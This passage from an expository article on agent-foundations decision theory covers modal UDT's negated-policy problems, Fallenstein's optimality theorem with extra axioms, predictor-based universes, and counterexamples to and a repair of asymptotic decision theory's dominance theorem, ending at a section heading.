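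### How modal UDT comes second

Vladimir Slepnev's modal UDT is a version of updateless decision theory written in provability logic. It works as follows:

1. Take the best outcome and go through the actions in order. For each action, check whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Take the first action for which there is a proof.
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
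3. If there is no proof for any action and any outcome, take action 1.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, this gives the answer that defenders of UDT want. If we call taking one box action 1 and leave out the two outcomes that can't occur, the best remaining outcome is getting the million. PA can prove from the description of the problem that the agent gets the million if it takes one box, so the first search succeeds and the agent takes one box.

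Suppose modal UDT faces the negated-policy problem designed against it, with two actions and two outcomes. A is the agent's action, and B is the action that the problem compares it with. PA can prove that A and B are the same, and therefore that the agent gets the second-best outcome, so U₁ is provably false and U₂ is provably true.

| Search | What PA would have to prove | What this amounts to | Result |
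|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 1 leads to the best outcome | the agent does not take action 1 | no proof |
| 2 | action 2 leads to the best outcome | the agent does not take action 2 | no proof |
| 3 | action 1 leads to the second-best outcome | a trivial truth | proof found, so the agent takes action 1 |
| 4 | action 2 leads to the second-best outcome | a trivial truth | never reached |

The third column uses the rule that a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Since PA can prove that U₁ is false, it can prove "if A₁, then U₁" exactly when it can prove that A₁ is false.

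Suppose the first search found a proof in PA that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent would then take action 1, so PA would have proved something false. We assumed that PA proves only truths, so there is no such proof.

The second search fails for the same reason. A proof that the agent doesn't take action 2 would make it take action 2. The third search succeeds because PA can prove that the agent gets the second-best outcome in any case, so the agent takes action 1 and gets that outcome.

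The second search fails even though the sentence it looks for is true, since the agent doesn't take action 2. We could work this out by assuming that PA proves only truths, but that assumption isn't available within PA. Solving the equations in GL shows that "the agent takes action 2" is equivalent to ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, which means that PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. This is false, but by Löb's theorem PA can't refute it unless PA is inconsistent.

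The theory "always take action 2" gets the best outcome here, since modal UDT takes action 1. It proves nothing, and it has no claim to be a good theory in general. In the negated-policy problem for "always take action 2", action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT can prove this in its first search, so it takes action 1 and gets the best outcome, while the other theory gets the second best. Each theory does better on one extensional problem, so neither does at least as well as the other on all of them. This gives us no reason to prefer "always take action 2".

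### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to every decision theory that can be written as a modal decision theory. But CDT and EDT weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which GL can't represent. A modal universe also only ranks outcomes, so it can't represent one prize being twice as valuable as another. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to CDT or EDT in their usual forms, though the informal recipe still does.

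Modal agents also can't randomise, since GL must prove that exactly one action occurs. The theorem therefore has no counterpart to drnickbone's ten-box problem.

The other omission is any limit on computation. Modal UDT moves on to the next search only when no proof exists, however long, and no program can determine this for every sentence of PA. Its description therefore uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. This is less of an obstacle in the modal setting because a program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, as *A primer on provability logic* notes. Two of the researchers on the prisoner's dilemma paper wrote a program that works out how modal agents behave towards each other, and it was fast enough to check the paper's examples. In the worst case, though, the calculation is thought to become impractical as the formulas get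 longer.

GL also doesn't record how long a proof is, so it can't settle Christiano's complaint that the rival wins only by computing for longer than the theory it beats. The complaint applies to a rival that first works out what T will do, but not to "always take action 2", which computes nothing, although choosing that rival for this problem requires knowing what modal UDT does. The results could probably extend to agents with limited time. Barasz and colleagues note that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length, and that all their theorems hold for programs that search only up to a suitable limit.

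The two-action example also suggests that modal UDT loses because its axioms are too weak, since PA can't prove a true sentence about what the agent does. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a strong enough consistency axiom lets modal UDT do at least as well as any given modal rival on any given provably extensional problem. But the strengthened agent follows a new theory, which fails its own negated-policy problem.

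## What can be proved instead, and where the proof stops

No modal decision theory does best on every extensional problem. But Fallenstein also proved that, for any provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it can use a true extra axiom chosen for that problem. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had earlier found a version of this result for agents that search only for proofs of limited length.

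### What an extra axiom can do

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a problem in which the only fact the agent lacks is whether PA is consistent. The agent can press a green button, which pays 5, or a red one, which pays 10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't. PA is consistent, so red is the better choice.

Modal UDT presses green. It begins by looking for a proof in PA that pressing red leads to 10. If there were one, the agent would press red, and PA could prove that it does by checking the proof. PA could then prove that the agent gets 10, which happens only if PA is consistent. So PA would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The first proof the agent finds is that green pays 5.

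Suppose we add the axiom "PA is consistent" and let the agent search for proofs in the stronger theory. It immediately finds a proof that red yields 10 and presses red. Its decision procedure is the same as before, but it can now prove one more fact about the payoffs.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein's theorem generalises this. For every provably extensional problem P, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any modal agent can get in P. PA + φ proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so we can describe the stronger agent in GL by replacing each □(…) in the definition of modal UDT with □(φ → …).

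The proof has four steps.

1. **Write down the true table of payoffs.** For each action *i*, take the agent that always does *i* and note its outcome, *f*(*i*). Any other agent also takes one of these actions, and because the problem is extensional, it gets the outcome in the table. So the best outcome in the table is the best that anyone can get. Call it *j*\*, and let *i*\* be the first action on the list that leads to it.
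2. **Turn the table into an axiom.** Let φ state, for every action *i*, that the agent that always takes *i* gets *f*(*i*). This is true because the table is. In the example above, PA can already prove the entry for green, and the entry for red amounts to the consistency of PA.
3. **Show that PA + φ proves that *i*\* leads to *j*\*.** Because the problem is provably extensional, PA proves that if modal UDT takes *i*\*, it gets whatever the agent that always takes *i*\* gets. According to φ, that is *j*\*.
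4. **Show that no misleading proof comes first.** Modal UDT checks the best outcomes first, so any earlier proof would be that some action *i* leads to an outcome *j* at least as good as *j*\*. The agent would then take *i*. Since PA and φ are true, everything they prove is true, so the agent really would get *j*. Nobody can do better than *j*\*, so *j* would have to be *j*\*. But then *i* would be an action before *i*\* that leads to *j*\*, and there isn't one.

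The fourth step relies on how modal UDT uses proofs. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so a less careful agent could prove that action 1 leads to disaster, take action 2 for that reason, and never discover that the proof gave it no information about action 1. Such proofs are called spurious. Modal UDT avoids this mistake on extensional problems because it takes the action its proof is about, so the proved outcome has to follow.

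Another safeguard is to "play chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. A sound theory therefore can't contain such a proof. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that this is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that Fallenstein's theorem should also hold for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken.

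The agent can be given a more general kind of axiom instead of the payoff table. Using the table itself may seem like cheating, since it is the answer to the problem. Write PA+1 for PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 for PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In GL, PA+*n* is PA plus the formula ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for *n* boxes in a row. As the same comment points out, each variable-free formula of GL can be settled in PA+*n* for large enough *n*, because it is equivalent to some combination of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, and ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies that all of these are false up to *n* boxes. The table consists of variable-free formulas, so the agent's designer needs to choose a large enough *n* but doesn't need to know which action is best.

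### Why one axiom is never enough

The theorem provides an axiom for each problem, but not one axiom that works for all of them. Modal UDT with any fixed axiom is itself a modal decision theory, so it has its own negated-policy problem.

In the two-action problem aimed at modal UDT with plain PA, for example, that agent takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while any agent that takes action 2 gets the best. Each entry in this payoff table holds exactly when the targeted agent takes action 1. PA can't prove that it does, because PA can't rule out ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, the case in which the agent would take action 2. PA+2 rules out this case because ¬□□⊥ is its axiom. So modal UDT with PA+2 proves that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and takes it.

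We can also aim a new problem at the PA+2 agent. Solving the equations as before shows that "this agent takes action 2" is equivalent to ¬□³⊥ ∧ □⁴⊥. That formula is false, but PA+2 can't refute it, so the agent takes action 1 and comes second. PA+4 can refute it, so modal UDT with PA+4 wins on this problem, but it loses on the problem aimed at itself.

| Modal UDT searches for proofs in | Problem aimed at the PA agent | Problem aimed at the PA+2 agent | Problem aimed at the PA+4 agent |
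|---|---|---|---|
| PA | second best | second best | second best |
| PA+2 | best | second best | second best |
| PA+4 | best | best | second best |

For every *n*, PA+(*n*+2) is strong enough for the problem aimed at the PA+*n* agent, but no agent in the series is strong enough for the problem aimed at it.

### Matching a rival

In response to the theorem on negated-policy problems, Christiano suggested a weaker standard for a good decision theory. If a theory's followers know what a rival does, they should do at least as well as the rival on any extensional problem. He thought UDT was essentially the only theory that could meet it.

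*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version of this for modal UDT. The result covers any modal decision theory T and any provably extensional problem. If φ is true, and PA + φ proves that T takes action *i* in the problem and gets outcome *j*, then modal UDT with PA + φ gets *j* or something better.

The proof relies on the problem being provably extensional, which means PA + φ also proves that modal UDT would get *j* by taking *i*. Modal UDT's search therefore ends there or earlier. If it ends earlier, the agent has found a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good as *j*, and as before, it does get that outcome. The original theorem follows if the rival is the agent that always takes the best action. The proof also shows that we need only one entry from the payoff table as an axiom.

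The standard fits Christiano's complaint that the rival in a negated-policy problem wins only because it computes for longer and so knows more, not because it is wiser. It is no surprise if an agent with 11 years to think beats one with 10, and the UDT agent could do equally well if we told it what its rival had decided.

The table above fits this view, since its agents all choose in the same way and differ only in what they can prove. But the theorem requires modal UDT to be able to prove what the rival *gets*, as well as what it decides. For example, the theory "always take action 2" beats modal UDT with plain PA. PA can easily prove that agents following this theory take action 2, but it can't prove that they get the best outcome, because that depends on what modal UDT does. So telling modal UDT about the rival's action wouldn't help.

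Telling the agent about its rival's outcome would help, but the setter can then design a new problem against the agent that has this information. A similar difficulty arises in Christiano's version of Newcomb's problem, where the opaque box would be empty if the UDT agent copied the CDT agent and took both boxes. If the UDT agent could prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, it would take both, and what it had proved would be false. So if its axioms are true, it can't prove this before it chooses.

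### Predicted instead of run

The theorem covers only provably extensional problems. In the natural examples, the setter runs the agent's program and bases the payoff on what the agent does. Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff looked at problems in which the payoff depends instead on what PA can prove about the agent. They found two such problems and showed that no modal decision theory can win both.

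In each universe, the agent presses a red or green button and gets a good or bad outcome. In the red universe, it gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it presses red. The green universe has the same rule for green. Each is easy to win separately, since "always press red" wins in the red universe and "always press green" wins in the green one.

The proof that no theory wins in both universes uses the fact that a modal decision theory refers to its universe only inside boxes. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every formula that begins with a box would be true, whatever the universe was like. The theory would then press the same button in both universes. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, the theory presses the same button in both universes".

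Suppose some theory wins in both universes. Then PA proves that the theory presses red in the red universe and green in the green one, and therefore that it presses different buttons. Together with the earlier result, this means PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that, so no theory wins in both.

Modal UDT presses the right button in both universes but still loses in the green one. In the red universe, its first search succeeds, and PA can prove that it presses red. In the green universe, it presses green only after three searches have failed. PA can confirm that a search succeeds by checking the proof, but it can never prove that a search of its own proofs fails. That would mean proving that there is something PA doesn't prove, which is the same as proving that PA is consistent. So PA can't prove that the agent presses green, and the agent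 gets the bad outcome, even though a setter that ran the program would have seen it press green.

The difference matters for Newcomb's problem too. When the predictor runs the agent, modal UDT takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In another version, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. An agent that always takes one box still gets the million. But solving the equations for modal UDT shows that all eight of its searches fail (one for each combination of two actions and four payoffs), so it falls back on its default action. If the default is to take one box, it finds the box empty, because PA couldn't prove that it would take only that box. The two agents make the same choice but only one gets the million, so this version of Newcomb's problem isn't extensional.

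This seems a poor reason to call the problem illegitimate. The predictor isn't looking for followers of any theory, and proof is a reasonable way to forecast what a program will do, even though it doesn't work for every program. LaVictoire didn't treat the result as a defect of the problems either. He was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because the theory fails at something an updateless theory ought to be able to do.

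### Fair, but not provably fair

Fallenstein found a more convoluted problem in which modal UDT does badly. The agent again presses red or green. Green always leads to the middle of three outcomes. Red leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent doesn't press red, and to the best outcome otherwise.

No agent gets the worst outcome, because that would require it to press red when PA proves that it doesn't, and PA proves only truths. Every agent that presses red gets the best outcome and every agent that presses green gets the middle one. This makes the problem extensional in fact, but modal UDT with plain PA still presses green.

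Modal UDT presses green because PA proves that pressing red leads to the worst outcome for this agent. The argument uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that red leads to the worst outcome. Modal UDT can always prove that green leads to the middle outcome, so it would press red only if it had first found a proof that red leads to the middle outcome or the best one. PA would then have proved that red leads to two different outcomes, and therefore that the agent doesn't press red. By the rules of the problem, red would then lead to the worst outcome. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that red leads to the worst outcome, then it does". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that red leads to the worst outcome.

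Fallenstein suspected that the problem isn't *provably* extensional, but hadn't tried to show it. We can confirm the suspicion by comparing an agent that always presses red with one that presses red if and only if PA is consistent. Both press red and get the best outcome. But for GL to prove that they get the same outcome whenever they take the same action, it would have to prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, meaning that if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove its own inconsistency. If PA could prove this, PA+1 could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the optimality theorem doesn't cover every problem in which agents that take the same action in fact get the same outcome.

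An extra axiom still helps here, since modal UDT with PA+1 presses red. But replacing "PA proves" with "PA+1 proves" in the rules gives a new problem on which the PA+1 agent fails.

Fallenstein worried more about what the example meant for judging an agent by what it would have got had it acted differently. The optimality theorem only compares modal UDT with other agents. *Third-person counterfactuals* defines what the same agent would have got by acting differently, based on what PA can prove about each action. Whenever this definition gives an answer for every action, modal UDT chooses the best action according to those answers. The post calls this result rather trivial, because modal UDT uses the same kind of proof to choose.

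In Fallenstein's problem, the definition assigns an outcome to each button, and it assigns the worst outcome to red. By this standard, modal UDT was right to press green. That seems wrong, because everyone who actually presses red gets the best outcome.

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* finds a similar fault in the problem where red pays 10 if PA is consistent. PA proves that if the agent presses red, it gets nothing. This is because the agent would press red only because its search had succeeded, which could happen only if PA were inconsistent. The proof therefore relies on inferring the cause of the action from the action itself. To find an action's effects in a causal model, we first cut the links between the action and its causes, which rules out this kind of inference. The post concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent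 of this step.

### A stronger predictor

In the red and green universes, the predictor uses the same axioms as the agent. LaVictoire conjectured that agents would do better if the predictor used much stronger axioms. He also had in mind a better agent, "escalating" modal UDT, which uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second and so on. Each search can then use the fact that the earlier ones failed.

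Suppose payoffs depend in a simple way on what this agent does and on what PA+100 proves it will do, and the agent makes fewer than 100 searches. LaVictoire conjectured that PA+100 would always predict the agent correctly, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both claims with the following two problems.

| | Agent presses green | Agent presses red, and PA+100 proves it presses green | Agent presses red, and PA+100 doesn't prove it presses green |
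|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for surprising the predictor | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty for surprising the predictor | 5 | 0 | 10 |

When there is a prize for surprise, the agent first looks for a proof that red leads to 10. If it found one, it would press red, and PA+100 would have to prove, falsely, that it presses green. So there is no such proof, and the agent presses green for 5. But PA+100 can't prove that the agent presses green, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent presses green. Red would then lead to 10, and the agent would find a proof of this and press red.

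When there is a penalty for surprise, PA+100 predicts the agent correctly, but the agent chooses badly. To press red for 10, the agent would need to prove in PA+1 that PA+100 won't predict green. That would mean proving that PA+100 is consistent, which PA+1 is too weak to do. So the agent presses green and gets 5, while an agent that always presses red gets 10. Apart from the numbers, this is Fallenstein's problem with PA+100 in place of PA.

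A stronger predictor removes the conflict between the red and green universes. If both use PA+100 instead of PA, one theory can win in both by pressing one button when its proof search succeeds and the other when it fails. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* generalises this to *N* actions. Each action has its own universe, which rewards the agent for taking it if PA+*M* proves that the agent does so. The commenter thinks, without giving a full proof, that a single theory can win in all *N* universes exactly when *M* is at least *N* − 1.

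To get a predictor that is always right about modal UDT, the post suggests adding every true Π₁ sentence to PA. A Π₁ sentence, such as "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA", states that every number passes some test that a program can carry out. Whenever a search fails, a predictor with these axioms could prove that it fails. But no program can list all the true Π₁ sentences, so no ordinary program could be this predictor.

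## A theorem about learned decisions that failed, and its repair

Modal UDT decides once, using proofs. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, faces the same kind of problem repeatedly and learns from the results. A natural goal for ADT is to do as well as its rivals in the long run, and the paper that introduced it claimed to prove a result like this for fair problems, roughly those that pay the same to any two agents that act alike. In 2018 Alex Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, argued in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* that the theorem is false.

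### Prices for mathematical claims

ADT gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. These probabilities can express uncertainty about a distant digit of π, or about the output of a program there has not been time to run. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

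*Logical Induction* (2016) sets a standard for such probabilities by imagining a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Every day, a separate process announces newly proved theorems. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a market whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit, where exploiting them means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The standard therefore rules out prices that are repeatedly wrong in a way an efficient program could detect, because a trader could exploit the error.

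A program can meet this standard. For any single trader, there are prices at which it can't profit from trading. The construction in *Logical Induction* combines all the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices that this supertrader can't exploit.

### How ADT chooses

The simplest way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to use it to compute the expected payoff of each action, then take the action with the highest. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that such an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, so an estimate that is mistakenly low can go uncorrected forever.

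ADT is meant to avoid this by using embedders. An embedder is a hypothesis about how the world responds to an agent. It is a function that takes an agent and returns a payoff between 0 and 1, possibly with some randomness. One embedder for Newcomb's problem puts the agent both in the room and in the predictor's model. Because an embedder is a function, we can give it a different agent and calculate what that agent would have earned, even if no agent ever acted that way.

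ADT starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies that it can imitate. In each round, it does the following:

1. It puts itself in each embedder's slot and asks the inductor for the expected payoff. If this differs from the payoff the inductor expects in reality by more than a small tolerance, ADT drops the embedder for that round. This is the reality filter, and its tolerance shrinks towards zero over time.
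2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff. An agent that always plays the best-looking strategy for a given embedder is the argmax agent for that embedder.
3. It picks the embedder whose argmax agent has the highest expected payoff and plays what that agent would play.

The third step is deliberately optimistic. If the chosen embedder overestimates the payoff, ADT earns less than expected, the embedder starts to fail the reality filter, and ADT switches to another. A correct embedder keeps passing the filter, provided the inductor learns the real payoff soon after each round.

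Optimism is safe only if the agent's list of hypotheses is finite. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time it is pressed. An infinite list could include the hypothesis that the button gives one shock and then pays out forever, the hypothesis that it gives two shocks first, and so on. After any number of shocks, some hypothesis consistent with them still implies that the next press will pay, so the agent keeps pressing.

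### The claimed theorem

The theorem concerns the argmax agent, which already knows the right embedder. It depended on several restrictions:

- Embedders must be continuous. If the inductor expects two agents to act almost alike, it must also expect the embedder to pay them almost the same.
- Each strategy on the list must settle down to fixed probabilities for each action.
- An embedder must settle down to a single payoff when its slot holds a strategy of this kind.
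- The argmax agent must use a continuous version of "pick the best", so that strategies with equal expected payoffs get equal probabilities.

Together these conditions exclude most games, even guessing the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. If the digits keep changing, a strategy that always guesses right never settles on one action. A strategy that always guesses 0 does settle, but its payoff keeps switching between 1 and 0.

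For the problems that remained, the theorem said that the argmax agent dominates every strategy on its list. Write *V*ᵢ(*a*) for what agent *a* earns in round *i* according to embedder *V*. Then *a* dominates *b* if

limsup (1/*t*) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ [*V*ᵢ(*b*) − *V*ᵢ(*a*)] ≤ 0 as *t* → ∞.

In words, *a*'s average shortfall compared with *b* is zero or less in the long run. So *a* can lose any amount while it is learning, as long as its average loss over all rounds becomes negligible.

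The proof grouped strategies by long-run payoff. The argmax agent eventually plays only strategies from the best group, and the proof relied on the inference that its behaviour must therefore approach that of the first strategy in the group. Appel rejects this inference because strategies that earn the same can act differently, and a mixture of them can earn less than any of them would alone.

A simple coordination game shows this. You and an opponent each choose left or right, and you get 1 if you match and 0 otherwise. Your opponent plays left with the same probability as you do. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1 every round. Since they are tied, the argmax agent plays each half the time. Its opponent does the same, so they match in half the rounds and the agent averages 0.5. The game doesn't target a particular theory. It also appears to meet all the restrictions, because both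 strategies and their payoffs are constant and a small change in the probabilities changes the payoff only slightly.

### The $10 box

Appel's other counterexample is the shiny-box problem. Whichever box your theory does not take contains $1,000, and the shiny box itself is worth $10 to you. Suppose the theory is "act as the argmax agent for this problem", and its list contains two strategies, "always take the shiny box" and "always take the plain box". Let *p* be the probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box.

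| Who is choosing | When the argmax agent would take the shiny box | When the argmax agent would take the plain box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 × *p* |
| Always shiny | $10 | $1,010 | $1,010 − $1,000 × *p* |
| The argmax agent | $10 | $0 | $10 × *p* |

The argmax agent chooses by comparing the first two rows. If the inductor puts *p* too low, the shiny strategy looks better and the agent takes the shiny box. If the inductor puts *p* too high, the agent takes the plain one. Either way the inductor's forecast errs in a predictable direction, and a trader could profit from this. The inductor therefore settles where the two strategies look equally good and it can't tell which one the agent will pick:

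$1,000 × *p* = $1,010 − $1,000 × *p*, so *p* = 1,010 / 2,000 = 0.505.

Each fixed strategy then averages $505 a round, while the argmax agent averages 0.505 × $10 = $5.05. The shortfall of $499.95 a round never shrinks, so the agent doesn't dominate either strategy.

(The post gives 50.25%, $502.50 and $5.025, which don't fit a $10 box. At 50.25%, the plain strategy does average $502.50, but the shiny one averages $10 + 0.4975 × $1,000 = $507.50, so the agent would not be indifferent. That percentage is right for a $5 box, but the agent would then average only about $2.51.)

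More experience doesn't help, because the agent has no false beliefs to correct. Someone who always took the plain box would average $505. The agent can check that the box it left behind in each past round held $1,000. But whenever it acts on that information, Omega has already taken that into account.

A commenter on the post objected that this problem may be ill-formed. The agent in the original paper has an adjustable setting, ε, and the theorem describes its behaviour in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. There may be no program that computes this limit, and then Omega would have nothing to run. If Omega used a particular value of ε instead, it would be targeting a different agent from the one in the theorem.

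Appel agreed that the problem doesn't work against the original version of ADT. But Appel had rewritten the theory so that the agent always outputs a definite action and can randomise only by using a source of random numbers in its environment. In this version, the argmax agent is an ordinary program that Omega can run.

The objection doesn't affect the matching game, where the embedder only has to copy what is in its slot. The original agent fails there, mixing evenly between left and right however small the setting is. The commenter accepted that this failure exposes an error in the proof, though a similar theorem might still have a valid proof. The rewritten agent handles the matching game, because it makes one definite move and its opponent makes the same one, but it fails on the $10 box.

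### Problems without regret

While trying to save the theorem, Appel looked for a narrower definition of fairness that would exclude the $10 box. Write am(*V*) for the argmax agent for embedder *V*, and 𝔼ₜ for the inductor's expectation in round *t*. An embedder *V* is regret-free if, for every embedder *W*,

liminf (𝔼ₜ[*V*ₜ(am(*V*)ₜ)] − 𝔼ₜ[*V*ₜ(am(*W*)ₜ)]) ≥ 0 as *t* → ∞.

The first term is what the agent expects to earn in *V* by optimising for *V*. The second is what it would expect to earn in *V* by optimising for *W* instead. In a regret-free problem, the agent never has lasting reason to wish it were wrong about which problem it faces.

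The $10 box fails this test. Let *W* be a world that pays only for taking the plain box. The argmax agent for *W* always takes the plain box. In the real problem it would average $505, while the agent that understands the real problem would average $5.05. The difference is −$499.95, so the problem isn't regret-free. The problem passes the test if Omega predicts whoever is choosing, because the argmax agent then takes the shiny box and no agent can do better.

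The same trick works for any fixed strategy, since some possible world rewards only that strategy. So in a regret-free problem, the argmax agent expects to do at least as well as every strategy on its list. The definition of a fair problem therefore nearly assumes the desired theorem.

Appel considers the definition inadequate because it protects only argmax agents. Suppose Omega targets some other theory, T, which always takes the shiny box. The $1,000 is then always in the plain box, and the argmax agent learns to take it. The agent has nothing to regret, so the problem counts as fair, although Omega has rigged it against T's followers in the same way that seemed unfair before.

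If regret were defined relative to the agent that is choosing, a bad agent's failures could be blamed on the decision problem. For example, an agent that always takes the option it thinks is second best would do better if it ranked the top two options in the wrong order, so even deciding whether to carry an umbrella would count as unfair to it. Appel raises a similar worry about simple agents.

### The conjecture and a game of chicken

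Appel then conjectured that if every embedder on ADT's list is regret-free, then on any embedder *V* that the reality filter doesn't eventually reject, ADT dominates the argmax agent for *V*. The post left this open after an attempted proof and two attempted disproofs failed.

The most promising disproof used chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* had already argued that two ADT agents would always crash in this game, because each would adopt a "spoofer" embedder in which the opponent sees the agent's strategy and swerves in response. Appel replied that if the agents kept crashing, the spoofer would predict a better result than they were getting, so the filter would drop it.

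The commenter answered with an embedder in which the opponent recognises the agent's program. The opponent responds differently to an ADT agent that always goes straight than to a simple program that does the same, so the embedder can reproduce the crashes and still make going straight look good. The original continuity condition forbids this embedder because the two agents act alike but get different payoffs. Whether ADT crashes may therefore depend on whether its list can include discontinuous embedders.

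Appel's own example needs no such embedder. Swerving pays 0.8, going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash pays 0. Both drivers run the same ADT program. They can swerve, go straight, or use a random source to swerve 90% of the time. Their list has two embedders:

- The copy embedder gives both drivers the strategy in the slot. Its best strategy is to swerve 90% of the time, which averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.
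- The delusion embedder gives the strategy to one driver only, while the other remains an ordinary ADT agent.

If we put ADT itself in the slot, both embedders describe the same game, so both pass the filter. If ADT always used the copy embedder, each driver would swerve 90% of the time. Going straight would then be worth 0.9 according to the delusion embedder, so ADT would switch to that embedder. If ADT always used the delusion embedder, the inductor would settle where swerving and going straight both looked worth 0.8. The copy embedder's 0.81 would then look better, so ADT would switch to the copy embedder.

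Appel found one stable outcome and was fairly sure there were no others. In it, ADT uses the copy embedder in 90% of rounds and the delusion embedder in the rest. The drivers then swerve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and each embedder's estimate for its best strategy is 0.81. But two copies of a program choose the same embedder in each round. Whenever they choose the delusion embedder, they both go straight and crash, so they actually average 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

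Appel couldn't show that the delusion embedder is regret-free, which the disproof requires. A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) stated that chicken is a counterexample to the original conjecture. The post explains why the filter can't remove the delusion embedder, but it doesn't address whether the embedder is regret-free. The conjecture is probably false, but the published argument still has this gap.

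### Adding a second filter

In the delusion embedder, going straight has an expected payoff of 0.81, but whenever ADT goes straight because of that embedder, it crashes and gets 0. The 0.81 comes from inserting the action while holding everything else fixed, as CDT would, and the 0 comes from supposing that the agent really chose the action, as EDT would.

Abram Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, discusses a similar gap in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin and the other wins by not matching. If the agent's opponent sees its coin before playing, the agent always gets 0. A CDT agent that treats the opponent's move as fixed comes to expect 1/2 from each side of the coin. Offered 1/4 not to play, it keeps playing. (The post names the EDT agent here, evidently by mistake.)

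Demski prefers to blame the agent's beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently, rather than call the game unfair, because experience could systematically correct those beliefs. On this approach, an agent should be designed so that the two figures agree, and a lasting gap between them no longer shows that the problem is illegitimate.

Appel's repair follows the same idea. A second filter drops an embedder if the difference between its CDT and EDT figures, multiplied by the probability that ADT will choose that embedder, is too large. The difference is weighted this way because the EDT figure is unreliable for choices that the agent almost never makes. Without the weighting, a rich trader could bet that a certain choice would turn out badly and so keep the agent from making it. The bet would then be called off and the trader would lose nothing, so it could repeat this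 every round.

In chicken, the delusion embedder has a gap of 0.81 and a 10% chance of being chosen, and the product is 0.081. As the tolerance shrinks, ADT can use that embedder less and less often. The copy embedder has no gap, so ADT uses it increasingly often and should average close to 0.81.

Appel used this filter and a more detailed reality filter to prove a version of the conjecture. Suppose an embedder *V* on ADT's finite list passes both filters in the long run. Suppose also that the inductor's expectations of the real payoff, and of what the argmax agent for *V* would earn in *V*, become accurate on average. Then ADT's average shortfall compared with that argmax agent shrinks to zero.

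The proof first shows that ADT can't keep choosing embedders that clearly fail a filter, since a trader could profit by betting against those choices. The embedders it chooses must therefore forecast roughly what it earns by choosing them. ADT chooses optimistically, so each of those forecasts is at least as high as the one for *V*. This means its actual earnings must be at least roughly as high as the forecast for *V*.

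The theorem doesn't show that a suitable *V* will be on the list. In the known examples where an accurate embedder fails the second filter, Appel found another equally accurate one that passes. But it is hard to guarantee that even a correct embedder will pass the reality filter when the tolerance shrinks at a given rate, and this may get harder if the list grows over time.

The repaired ADT may also no longer solve Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. Solving that problem was ADT's main attraction. A commenter on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* knew of no case in which the repaired theory beats an agent that takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to the inductor. The inductor's expectations, treated as an embedder, always pass both filters, and no other embedder that passes can offer a higher payoff.

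The same commenter thought that the theorem compares ADT with the wrong agent, because matching an argmax agent is an achievement only if no other agent can do much better. In the problem with the $10 box, for example, suppose the list includes the embedder in which Omega predicts whoever is choosing. The repaired agent should then learn to take the shiny box and earn $10 almost every round, which leaves it no lasting shortfall against the argmax agent for that embedder. But if Omega is really targeting ADT, any other agent that takes the plain box gets $1,000.

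## Conditions under which a learner can be shown to do well

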